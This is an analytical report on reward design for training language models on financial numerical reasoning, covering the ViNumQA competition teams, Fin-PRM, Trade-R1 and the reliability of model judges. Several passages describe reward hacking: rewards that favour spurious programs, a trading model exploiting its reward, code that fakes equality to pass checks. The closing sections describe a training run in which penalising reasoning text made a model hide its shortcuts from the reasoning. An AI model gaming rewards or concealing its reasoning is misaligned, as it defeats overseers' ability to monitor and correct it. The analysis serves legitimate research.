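The competition's dataset, ViNumQA, has 4,074 questions. The organizers translated 2,005 of them from FinQA and based the other 2,069 on Vietnamese financial reports from 2020 to 2025. Teams received 2,993 questions for training, 584 for validation and 497 as a public test set. A private test set decided the ranking.

FinQA's experts wrote the gold programs for the translated half. Gemini Pro and GPT-4o wrote the questions and programs for the new half, and people reviewed them. Program accuracy on the new questions therefore partly measures how closely a model's programs resemble those that Gemini Pro and GPT-4o tend to write.

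The new questions also leave more room for mismatches. According to Le and colleagues' later journal article, table operations such as `table_sum` make up about 16% of the operations in the new half, compared with 2% in FinQA. A model can often replace a table operation with a series of additions, but FinQA's script rejects the substitution.

Some gold programs are doubtful too. Dinh, Ngo and colleagues print one in *Two-Stage Training with Reinforcement Learning for Vietnamese Financial Numerical Reasoning* for a question that asks for the technology retailer CDW's smallest foreign currency translation loss, in millions. The table has one row per year, and both columns contain the same figures.

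| Year | Exchange differences | Accumulated other comprehensive loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | −61.1 | −61.1 |
| 2014 | −16.6 | −16.6 |
| 2013 | −6.3 | −6.3 |

The gold program applies `table_max` to two equal numbers in the 2013 row and returns −6.3. It never compares the years, which is the comparison that matters. If the 2014 loss had been 5.0, the program would still return −6.3. FinQA's operations can't work down a column, so a model can match this program only by choosing the year before it writes anything.

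### HUSTUET's reward

The winning team, HUSTUET, called its method program-centric policy optimization. Chu and colleagues define the reward as

$$R = V\,(0.7 + 0.2\,E + 0.1\,B)$$

$V$ is 1 for a valid program and 0 for an invalid one, and $E$ is 1 if the result equals the gold answer and 0 otherwise. The brevity bonus $B$ is 1 if the program has fewer operations than the gold program, 0.5 if it has the same number and 0.1 if it has more.

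| Program | Shorter than gold | Same length | Longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, right result | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Valid, wrong result | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Invalid | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formula for this reward uses the gold program only to count its operations, and doesn't compare the operands or the choice of operations. Chu and colleagues explain that $V$ encourages correct syntax. The formula therefore doesn't measure program accuracy, although they write that program correctness drives the reward and that the result is a secondary check. Le and colleagues likewise credit the win partly to a reward that prioritized program accuracy.

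HUSTUET sampled five programs per question. Suppose the five below answer the question about Entergy's revenue growth.

| Program | Derivation | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| `subtract(959.2, 991.1), divide(#0, 991.1)` | gold program | 0.95 | +0.70 |
| `divide(959.2, 991.1), subtract(#0, const_1)` | valid alternative | 0.95 | +0.70 |
| `divide(959.2, 991.1)` | wrong, stops early | 0.80 | +0.28 |
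| `subtract(959.2, 991.1)` | wrong, stops early | 0.80 | +0.28 |
| `subtract(959.2, 991.1), divide(#0` | won't run | 0 | −1.96 |

The mean reward is 0.70 because one program won't run, so both unfinished calculations score above average and training makes them more likely. When every program in a group is valid, the 0.7 for validity is added to every reward, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group mean. If the programs are also equally long, the advantages are the same as with an ordinary execution reward. Le and colleagues' journal article lists no invalid answers from HUSTUET on the public test, so most groups late in training probably contained only valid programs.

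The brevity bonus matters most when every program in a group gives the right result. On the question about the $42 shares, the gold program has four operations and receives a reward of 0.95. The spurious program that omits the price has two and receives 1.00. In a group with four copies of the gold program and one spurious program, the spurious one gets an advantage of +2.00 and the gold programs get −0.50 each, so a bonus intended to favor clear derivations would train the model to leave out the price.

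The large credit for validity also makes it risky to use this reward on an untrained model. When the gold program has two steps, a meaningless one-step program such as `add(1, 1)` earns 0.80. If a share $f$ of the model's real attempts are invalid and the rest have two steps, the real attempts earn more than this on average only if the share with right results exceeds $0.25 + 3.75f$. HUSTUET's 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, got 16.5% of the public test right before training, which is below that threshold even with no invalid programs. After imitation training it got 78% right, which is above the threshold unless more than about 14% of its attempts are invalid. *Code-Interactive Visual Reasoning for Financial Candlestick Understanding* (2026), which trains a model to analyze price charts with code, gives less credit for successful execution, with a weight of 0.15 out of 1.

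Chu and colleagues searched for the weights that gave the highest program accuracy on the validation set. Program accuracy therefore influenced training indirectly, but the reward still can't distinguish between two valid programs with the same length and result.

The table shows the public test scores of Qwen3-8B at each stage.

| Training | Execution accuracy | Program accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.50 | 15.09 |
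| Imitation, Vietnamese questions only | 69.25 | 66.23 |
| Imitation, with FinQA in English | 78.07 | 73.84 |
| Imitation with FinQA, then GRPO | 82.49 | 77.87 |

The reward stage added about four points to each score, as it did for gemma-3-12b-it, another model the team tried. Training on FinQA's English questions had raised Qwen3-8B's program accuracy by almost twice as much. Chu and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that GRPO brought the programs closer to the reference forms. About 95% of the correct results had a matching program before GRPO, and 94% did after it. The model got more questions right, as expected from a reward based mostly on the result.

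### MoFin's reward

The Vietnam Finance team described its system as Nguyen, Vo and colleagues, in *MoFin*. They added up four rewards:

- a reward for having all the required tags in the right order;
- a softer version that gives credit for each tag that appears once and penalizes extra ones;
- a reward for a program whose text matches the reference, with or without differences in spacing;
- a reward for the result, with full credit for an exact match and less for a result within 10% of the gold answer.

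The third reward is the only one in the competition that compares a program's contents with the annotator's program. It is also stricter than program accuracy, because it doesn't count `add(a, b)` as a match for `add(b, a)`. A valid program that differs from the annotator's loses this credit but still earns the credit for its result.

The 10% allowance is generous for growth rates. A model that divides by the later year's figure instead of the earlier one still earns partial credit for rises of up to about 11% and falls of up to about 9%.

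Nguyen and colleagues don't report the weights of the four rewards, so readers can't calculate the reward a given program received. Their discussion section also describes a simpler design that checks the syntax and whether the reasoning and program are present. They call automatic rewards for program accuracy unreliable because they couldn't list every equivalent form of a solution. They tried using a language model with 7 billion parameters to judge equivalence, but doubted its reliability too.

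FinQA's public script uses algebra to compare programs, so listing every equivalent form isn't necessary. A team could have used that script as its reward and accepted that it would reject some correct programs. None of the three teams did, although program accuracy decided the ranking.

*Mixture-of-Minds*, a table system, rewards programs partly for their similarity to reference code. It measures the overlap in table operations with an F1 score, so a program can earn partial credit without copying the reference. Its separate planning model gets 90% of its reward from BLEU, a machine-translation measure of the word sequences shared with a reference plan. A sound plan in different words would lose much of that reward. A plan that usually led to wrong answers could also become a reference, because one right answer among those sampled from it was enough.

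### UIT_BlackCoffee's reward

Dinh and colleagues' team, UIT_BlackCoffee, used the simplest reward.

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| The program won't run | −2 |
| It runs but gives the wrong result | 0 |
| It runs and gives the right result | +1 |

This reward differs from APOLLO's only in giving a wrong result 0 instead of −1. Because GRPO rescales the rewards in each group, only the relative sizes of the gaps between them matter. The gap between an invalid program and a valid but wrong one is twice the gap between a wrong program and a right one under UIT_BlackCoffee's reward, and 3.75 times under HUSTUET's when the programs are as long as the gold program. In a group with one right, two wrong and one invalid program, the wrong programs get an advantage of +0.23 under UIT_BlackCoffee's reward and +0.38 under HUSTUET's.

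The three rewards also treat the question about the $42 shares differently.

| Program | HUSTUET | MoFin | UIT_BlackCoffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold program | 0.95 | credit for text and result | +1 |
| 2010 total divided by 2009 total, minus 1 | 0.95 | credit for result | +1 |
| Change in the number of shares (spurious) | 1.00 | credit for result | +1 |

Only MoFin's reward scores the gold program higher than the spurious one, and it gives the valid alternative the same score as the spurious one.

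UIT_BlackCoffee's reward does not use the gold program, but Dinh and colleagues report that GRPO raised program accuracy on the public test from 61% to 84%, and execution accuracy from 65% to 85%. Rewarding correct results can improve program accuracy because a model first trained to imitate gold programs usually writes a program similar to the gold one when it gets an answer right.

But the size of that gain is doubtful. UIT_BlackCoffee scored 69.67% for program accuracy on the private test, about 14 points lower than on the public one. HUSTUET's program accuracy fell by only 1.2 points between the two tests, so the private questions can't have been that much harder. Le and colleagues' journal article gives UIT_BlackCoffee's public scores as 65.19% and 61.57%, which match its model's scores before GRPO. The team may have submitted an early version to the public leaderboard, or the 84% figure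 may be wrong. If the private questions were about as hard as the public ones, GRPO's real gain in program accuracy was closer to 8 points than 23.

Another of the team's experiments supports the same conclusion. When a keyword filter kept only 60% of the sentences on each page, the same reward raised program accuracy from 55% to 60%. This gain of 5 points is far smaller than 23, although the filter limited the possible gain by removing some necessary facts.

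Dinh and colleagues examined 78 errors on the public test. They attribute 57% to faulty logic, 43% to units, such as 60% in place of 0.6, and 10% to operands in the wrong order. In 6%, about five cases, the result was right but the program didn't match the expected one. The shares add up to 116%, so some errors must fall into more than one category. The unit errors suggest the model had not fully learned the dataset's conventions by the end of the reward stage.

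### The agent without training

The fourth team, Innovation-LLM, used a language model without training it further. *A Graph-Based Agent Approach to Numerical Reasoning Question Answering* (Nguyen, Ha and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's agent, which splits a question into three to five smaller ones and looks up the figure for each. The agent then writes 15 programs, sorts operands whose order doesn't matter, and submits the most common program. If two programs tie, it chooses the shorter.

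The agent got the dataset's conventions from its prompt. The prompt contains instructions to leave a percentage as a fraction, subtract the old value from the new one, and use only the listed operations. It also includes worked examples in the dataset's style.

Without training, Qwen3-8B answered 16.50% of the public test correctly with HUSTUET's prompt and 41.05% with Innovation-LLM's simple prompt. The full agent reached 78.47%. The model was the same each time, so an inability to do the calculations can't explain most of its early failures.

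The developers also removed parts of the agent to see what each contributed on the public test.

| Version | 8B, execution | 8B, program | 32B, execution | 32B, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 78.47 | 71.83 | 81.29 | 75.25 |
| One program, no vote | 72.84 | 62.58 | 79.48 | 66.80 |
| Vote, but no smaller questions | 78.38 | 70.91 | 80.91 | 74.65 |

Splitting questions added less than one point to any of these scores, although Le and colleagues praise it. Voting added far more, raising execution accuracy by 1.8 points and program accuracy by 8.5 points with the 32-billion-parameter model.

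### Scores on the private test

The percentages are consistent with a private test of 676 scored questions, or 675 for the agent's larger version. The last column uses those totals to count the questions where the result was right but the program didn't match the gold program.

| Entry | Reward | Execution accuracy | Program accuracy | Right result, no match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUSTUET | validity, result, brevity | 79.88 | 76.63 | 22 of 540 (4.1%) |
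| MoFin | format, text match, result | 81.95 | 75.00 | 47 of 554 (8.5%) |
| UIT_BlackCoffee | result, penalty if it won't run | 74.26 | 69.67 | 31 of 502 (6.2%) |
| Innovation-LLM, 8B | none | 79.14 | 69.82 | 63 of 535 (11.8%) |
| Innovation-LLM, 32B | none | 84.00 | 74.07 | 67 of 567 (11.8%) |

HUSTUET scored 11 questions higher than MoFin on program accuracy and 14 lower on execution accuracy. Each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, or ten questions, so either difference could be due to chance. The MoFin paper says its system ranks first, which is true only for execution accuracy among models that met the competition's size limit.

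The agent's larger version competed in a second track, which had no size limit. HUSTUET had higher program accuracy on the leaderboard, but the agent took first place because no other team submitted a report for that track.

### Differences besides the reward

The competition doesn't show which reward works best, because the teams also differed in almost everything else.

| Team | Model | Training examples | GRPO attempts per question | Programs in the final vote |
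|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUSTUET | Qwen3, 8B | 14,661 | 5 | no vote reported |
| MoFin | Qwen2.5, 7B | about 3,800 | 4 | 10 |
| UIT_BlackCoffee | Qwen3, 14B, compressed | 2,993 | 4 | no vote reported |
| Innovation-LLM | Qwen3, 8B or 32B | none | none | 15 |

Voting helped MoFin more than its reward did. On the private test, GRPO raised its execution accuracy from 71.45% to 74.11%, and voting among ten programs raised it further to 81.95%. Without the vote, MoFin would have been well behind HUSTUET on execution accuracy. The model's ten attempts all agreed on only 587 of the 1,625 private questions.

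HUSTUET had the most training data, including every FinQA question in English with its gold program. The organizers had translated about half of their dataset from FinQA, including 210 of the 497 public test questions, so HUSTUET's model had probably seen the English originals of many test questions. MoFin may have had a smaller advantage of the same kind, because it used 3,247 translated FinQA questions.

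The rules may not have applied equally either. The printed rules for the size-limited track allowed at most 13 billion parameters and prohibited external language models during training. HUSTUET generated its training explanations with a 235-billion-parameter model, and MoFin used OpenAI's o3 for translation. UIT_BlackCoffee's model originally had 14 billion parameters. The team counts it as 8.7 billion after quantization, but quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits without reducing the number of parameters.

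The papers contain other inconsistencies that affect how much weight their results can bear.

- The organizers' first paper gives MoFin execution accuracies of 68.54% on table questions, 46.27% on text questions and 38.71% on questions that need both. It gives the total as 81.95%, which is impossible because an average can't exceed all its parts. The three scores come from the public test, on which the journal article gives a total of 60.16%.
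- MoFin's own paper attributes 60.16% to the untrained model in one place and to a fine-tuned one in another. Its table of progress compares that public score with private scores for the later stages, so it can't show what imitation added.
- The same paper gives the length of GRPO training as both 100 steps and about 3,500.
- HUSTUET and MoFin put the private test at 1,625 questions, and MoFin's paper also says 497. Neither number fits the published scores. The organizers may have scored only part of the set.

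### Better reasoning or the annotators' habits

Le and colleagues describe execution accuracy as getting the right answer and program accuracy as "reasoning in the right way". They therefore consider HUSTUET's system the most reliable. Chu and colleagues treat the gap between MoFin's two scores as a sign that some answers were right by coincidence.

Program accuracy catches some wrong programs that reach the right number by coincidence. HUSTUET came close to the highest execution accuracy in its track without a reported vote, so it didn't win only by copying the annotators' style.

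But most of the mismatches that the papers describe are differences of style. Innovation-LLM's paper gives an example in which a company's first-quarter profit of 1,041 is 29.2% of its annual target. The gold program calculates the target as `divide(1041, 0.292)`. The agent wrote `divide(29.2, 100), divide(1041, #0)`, which is equally valid and returns the same 3,565.07, but is marked wrong under program accuracy. The gold programs don't follow a single convention either. In an example from Le and colleagues' journal article, the annotated program divides one percentage by 100 and leaves the other as `23.1%`.

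That article also examines why a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters had lower program accuracy than execution accuracy. The two main causes were that the model wrote long chains of arithmetic instead of table operations, and that it wrote numbers such as `10.0` where the gold program has `10`, neither of which is a mistake in reasoning.

The organizers' other baselines make the habits reading stronger still. The table gives public test scores.

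| Model | Training | Execution accuracy | Program accuracy | Right results without a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1B | imitation | 60.76 | 57.95 | 4.6% |
| Llama, 8B | imitation | 73.64 | 70.82 | 3.8% |
| HUSTUET, 8B | imitation, then GRPO | 82.49 | 77.87 | 5.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | none, one example in the prompt | 42.86 | 39.24 | 8.5% |

When the 1-billion-parameter Llama model gets an answer right, its program matches the annotators' more often than HUSTUET's does, probably because Llama learned their style by imitation and had little else to draw on. Unmatched programs are therefore unlikely to be mainly a sign of bad reasoning. Such a small model is also unlikely to understand financial reports better than GPT-5 mini, which gave 42 invalid answers and probably got many more questions wrong because the conventions were unfamiliar.

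Similarly, HUSTUET's 235-billion-parameter teacher model scored 30.78% on program accuracy, while the 8-billion-parameter student scored 73.84% after imitation. The student can't have gained that lead from the teacher's reasoning alone, so it must have learned a good deal from the gold programs about what the annotators expected.

Voting gives the clearest evidence because it doesn't change the model's weights. When the 32-billion-parameter agent submitted its most common program instead of a single attempt, its program accuracy rose almost five times as much as its execution accuracy. Most of that extra gain must come from correct answers whose programs now matched the reference. Voting makes the submitted program more conventional, though it can also remove a few programs that reach the right answer by luck.

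The results on text questions are harder to interpret. On the public test, HUSTUET answered 82.35% of them correctly but matched the reference program on only 67.65%. Le and colleagues conclude that models struggle to formulate a correct program from prose. But prose also contains more percentages and mixed units, which a model can convert in several valid ways, so a correct program may not match the reference. The two scores differ by ten questions, and reading those ten programs could settle the matter.

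The ranking depends on what share of the unmatched programs were valid. If this share is the same for every team, and the rare spurious programs that match the gold one are ignored, HUSTUET derived more answers properly than MoFin only if the share was below 44%. Against the agent's larger version, the limit is about 40%. Given the examples in the papers, the true share is probably higher than both limits, so the winner by program accuracy probably didn't have the most valid derivations. Outsiders can't check this because the organizers haven't released the private test's gold programs and answers.

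## Judging written reasoning instead of a program

A developer can keep free-form answers instead of asking for a program, and have a second model score the steps of the reasoning rather than only match the final answer. This second model is often a process reward model, trained to predict whether each step of a solution is good.

### How Fin-PRM labels a solution

In *Fin-PRM*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained such a model for finance. They took multiple-choice questions from CFLUE, a Chinese benchmark of financial knowledge that includes experts' explanations of the answers. They had DeepSeek-R1 write step-by-step solutions and kept 3,000, all for questions that a smaller model got right with reasoning but wrong without it. They then gave each step three scores between 0 and 1.

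- **Importance.** A model continues the solution from this step eight times. The score is the share of continuations that reach the right answer.
- **Quality.** A judge model with 235 billion parameters rates the step's logic, its correctness and whether it helps to solve the problem.
- **Accuracy.** The same judge decides whether the step moves towards the known right answer, and whether its claims agree with definitions taken from the expert's explanation. The score is the average of these two yes/no verdicts.

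If the three scores are $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$, the combined score is

$$r_{\text{step}} = \frac{e^{r_1} r_1 + e^{r_2} r_2 + e^{r_3} r_3}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2} + e^{r_3}}$$

and the step counts as good if this is above 0.5. The formula gives the most weight to the highest score, which makes it lenient. A step with scores of 1, 0 and 0 gets 0.58 and passes.

This leniency would allow spurious derivations, because the importance score is itself an outcome reward. Suppose a step in the question about the $42 shares proposes to calculate only the change in the number of shares. Nearly every continuation would reach the gold answer, −6.43%, so the step could get full marks for importance and count as good even if the judge gave it zero for everything else.

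The label for the whole solution depends on the final answer and on coverage, the share of the relevant financial concepts that the solution uses. A right answer is worth 1 point, full coverage is worth 1.5, and a solution passes if it scores more than 1.25. A solution with the right answer therefore passes if it covers more than a sixth of the concepts, and one with a wrong answer can still pass if it covers more than five-sixths.

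Fin-PRM is an 8-billion-parameter model that learned to predict both labels from the question and the solution alone. One of the paper's examples asks what a bank calls business that stays off its balance sheet and earns fees. The second step compares all four options, finds the right one and scores 0.769. The last two steps, which consider possible misconceptions and review the earlier work, score 0.839 and 0.837. The average score is 0.71 over the first two steps and 0.75 over all six, so the steps added after the answer was found raised the average. A model trained on this average might learn to add unnecessary reviews.

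### Fin-PRM in the GRPO reward

For reinforcement learning, Zhu and colleagues mix Fin-PRM's scores with the ordinary reward for a right answer:

$$R = (1-\delta)\,R_{\text{ans}} + \delta\,(\bar{s} + t), \qquad \delta = 0.5$$

$R_{\text{ans}}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\bar{s}$ is the average step score, and $t$ is the score for the whole solution. If both scores run from 0 to 1, a right answer adds 0.5 to the reward, and Fin-PRM's two scores can together add as much as 1. A wrong answer with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 would earn 0.85, more than the 0.75 for a right answer with scores of 0.3 and 0.2.

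When every attempt at a question is right, Fin-PRM can still rank them, so the model keeps training on that question. This could help it move from spurious derivations to sound ones. However, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so even a tiny difference in scores can produce large advantages. If five of six right answers get identical scores and the sixth gets 0.01 more, the sixth has an advantage of +2.24 and the others have −0.45 each.

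Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with different reward sources, using six attempts per question. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Reward | CFLUE | FinQA |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer only | 67.2 | 59.5 |
| Right answer and Fin-PRM | 70.5 | 62.8 |

Fin-PRM also did better than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model for mathematics. Still, most of the improvement on CFLUE came from rewarding right answers, since the model scored 45.3% before training. The FinQA gain is more interesting because Fin-PRM learned from Chinese multiple-choice questions, which have little in common with calculations from an English table. But other papers report scores below and above 62.8% for the same model without training. The comparison also covers only final answers, so it doesn't show whether the reasoning became sounder.

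Two other experiments help separate financial expertise from a general ability to recognize good solutions. In the first, Zhu and colleagues used reward models to choose 1,000 solutions for imitation training. Fin-PRM's choices raised the CFLUE score from 45.3% to 58.2%, while those of the mathematics model of similar size raised it to 56.5%, so the financial training added less than two points. In the second, each reward model picked the best of 16 answers. Fin-PRM beat a simple majority vote by more than 5 points on CFLUE, but on mathematics problems it scored 63.0%, slightly below the vote's 63.3%.

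### Trade-R1 and decisions without a right answer

A program can calculate the answer to a FinQA question, but not which shares to buy. Share picks can be scored later by their market returns, but those returns can reward bad reasoning or penalise good reasoning. In *Trade-R1*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to pick shares from daily news. The market part of its reward was how far the picks beat a Chinese share index over the next ten days, after trading costs.

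A judge model scores three relationships:

- whether the evidence supports the reasoning;
- whether the decision follows from the reasoning;
- whether the decision agrees with the evidence.

The average is a consistency score $s$ between 0 and 1. Trade-R1 needs a judge for both tasks. In FinQA, checking the operands' sources covers part of the first task, and the interpreter does the second exactly because a program's result always follows from its steps.

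The researchers tried two ways to combine $s$ with the market return $r$. One adds a fixed bonus, $r + 2s$. The other scales the return:

$$R = \begin{cases} r\,(0.5 + s) & \text{if } r > 0 \\ r\,(2 - s) & \text{if } r \le 0 \end{cases}$$

A 4% gain counts as 6% with perfect consistency and 2% with none. A 4% loss counts as a 4% loss with perfect consistency and an 8% loss with none. Gains and losses need different formulas because multiplying the return $r$ by the consistency score $s$ would make a loss count for less when the reasoning is bad. A model trained with that simpler rule learned to exploit it, and its consistency averaged 0.711 on profitable picks and 0.578 on losing ones. The model had no access to the outcomes in advance, so perhaps it wrote weaker arguments for riskier picks.

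The next table gives results for July to October 2025, averaged over five runs for the trained models. All training used Chinese data.

| Reward | Return, China | Consistency, China | Return, US | Consistency, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.60% | 0.897 | 16.90% | 0.774 |
| Market return only | 37.62% | 0.437 | 12.63% | 0.659 |
| Fixed bonus | 39.38% | 0.956 | 11.40% | 0.758 |
| Scaled return | 37.76% | 0.974 | 15.34% | 0.777 |

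With only the market reward, the model made more money in China, but its reasoning became less consistent with the evidence. This suggests that reasoning may get worse when only outcomes are rewarded. Adding the judge prevented the decline, but the last two models were trained to raise the consistency score, so their high scores in China aren't independent evidence of good reasoning. On American shares, the scaled reward left consistency almost unchanged from before training, and every trained model earned less than the untrained one. Four months of returns provide little evidence about investment skill.

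### What prose can express

Prose can express answers that FinQA's language can't. The best answer to the question about a company's 2009 interest expense is that the page doesn't contain the figure, and FinQA's ten operations can't express that answer. Python could return a message saying so, but a rule that accepts only numbers would reject it.

Prose also lets a model state which definition it chose. In the American Water Works question, it could explain that it left out interest and penalties because they were a year-end balance. A program can leave them out too, but the reason would have to go in a comment.

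Rewarding such answers requires a judge that can recognize them. Fin-PRM's reward wouldn't be enough by itself, because "the page doesn't say" earns nothing from its right-answer term when the gold answer is a number. *FIRE* (2026), a financial benchmark, scores open-ended answers with a model trained on human scores and the annotators' reasons for them. This captures more than a numeric match can, but the quality of the scores depends on the annotators' judgment and how well the model imitates it.

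### How a judge and an interpreter go wrong

A judge can notice that a question asks about total value and the solution never mentions the price, an omission that an interpreter can't detect because it runs only the code. But fluent writing can persuade a judge to accept a mistake, while an interpreter returns −49 for `subtract(713, 762)` regardless of any comments in the code.

*Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (Fetanat, 2026) compared model judges' scores on programming problems with the results of running the code. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, a 72-billion-parameter judge scored models about 5 to 9 points higher than the tests did. Across two sets of programming problems, two judges each gave an untrained model over 95% when one acceptable answer out of 32 was enough, which left little room to measure improvement.

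Such generous scores are also a problem in training. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that if a judge gives every attempt in a GRPO group the same score, multiplying the execution reward by a function of that score adds no information about which reasoning is better. This is still approximately true when the scores are nearly equal, as long as some attempts succeed and others fail. If all of them succeed, the small differences between scores determine the whole update, even when those differences are noise.

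Running code isn't automatically reliable either. Fetanat found that the study's checker had never called HumanEval's test function, so it passed programs without testing them. A program could also return an object written to compare as equal to any expected answer. Programs can create such an object in Python but not in FinQA's small language. Persuasive text can't change an interpreter's result, but the code that compares that result with the gold answer may still be faulty.

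When a programmed check scores an answer wrongly, a developer can usually find the faulty line, fix it, and rerun the check on old answers. A judge model's mistake is harder to trace because its score comes from billions of weights, and a new instruction that fixes one case may change the scores of others.

### Cost

A judge has to score every attempt, which comes to 192 solutions per training step with 32 questions in a batch and six attempts at each. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), which has a judge mark answers against a list of criteria, reports that calls to the judge take up most of the training time. Running a FinQA program, by contrast, takes a few arithmetic operations.

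Fin-PRM takes less compute to use than a judge that writes out its verdict, because it scores all the steps in one pass. Most of the compute goes into labeling its training data. If a typical solution has six steps, like the bank example, labeling 3,000 solutions takes 144,000 continuations and 54,000 calls to the large judge for the step scores alone. FinQA's gold programs also took a lot of work to produce, but they already exist.

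Long documents also make judging slower. Trade-R1's inputs averaged about 30,000 tokens. Sun and colleagues cut the judge's input to about 10,000 by retrieving only passages about the chosen shares, which halved the evaluation time. The trained model's results in China also improved, and its consistency score rose from 0.807 to 0.974. However, the software picks passages for their similarity to the model's own output, so the judge may not see evidence that the model ignored.

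### Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning

Rewarding the text of the reasoning can also change what a model will write. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts, a form of reward hacking, to a model's written reasoning.

The measurements come from a small run that wasn't part of any production model. Google reports them in the accompanying safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), and Cheng (2026) quotes them in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

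| Measurement | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Features of solutions that go with hacking | up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The first two figures are relative changes. The 61% drop is in how often hacking-related words appeared, not in how many shortcuts came with an explanation. The last row gives the share of hacks that the reasoning mentioned, which fell from 88.8% to 63.6% by the end.

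In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, hacking-related words stayed about equally common throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in those words. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the rise in hacking, since the quoted comparison covers only the wording. Google cites the result to explain why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

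Fin-PRM's reward looks for good steps, while Google's penalty looks for admissions of cheating, but both put similar pressure on the text. Suppose a model writes, "I'm not sure the price matters, but the share counts give −6.43%." If the judge marks this down, the model could learn either to check the price or to leave out the doubt. Trade-R1's market-only run is still a reason to reward reasoning, because the quality of the reasoning fell without a judge. Together, the two results suggest measuring the reasoning with a judge not used in training, so that a decline remains visible.

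### Whether the lesson applies to programs

A written explanation can describe one calculation while the model gets its answer from another. This can't happen with a program, because running the program produces the answer. If the model writes `subtract(713, 762), divide(#0, 762)`, the result of −6.43% comes only from the share counts. If a penalty makes the model stop writing that program, the model has to submit a different one.

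The different program may still hide a trick, such as rebuilding a typed-in answer from approved constants. But the trick remains in the code, where a source check, algebra or an altered table may expose it, whereas some of the evidence had disappeared from the text after Google's penalty.

Variable names and comments in a Python program only explain the code. If a judge scores them, training can reward the model for making them look good, as it can with prose.

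The program also doesn't show why the model chose its calculation, such as why it left out a share price or named four American drivers. If the model reasons in prose before writing the program, that prose may include the reason, though it can also be incomplete or wrong. Rewarding only the program, and not the prose, puts less pressure on the model to hide its reason.
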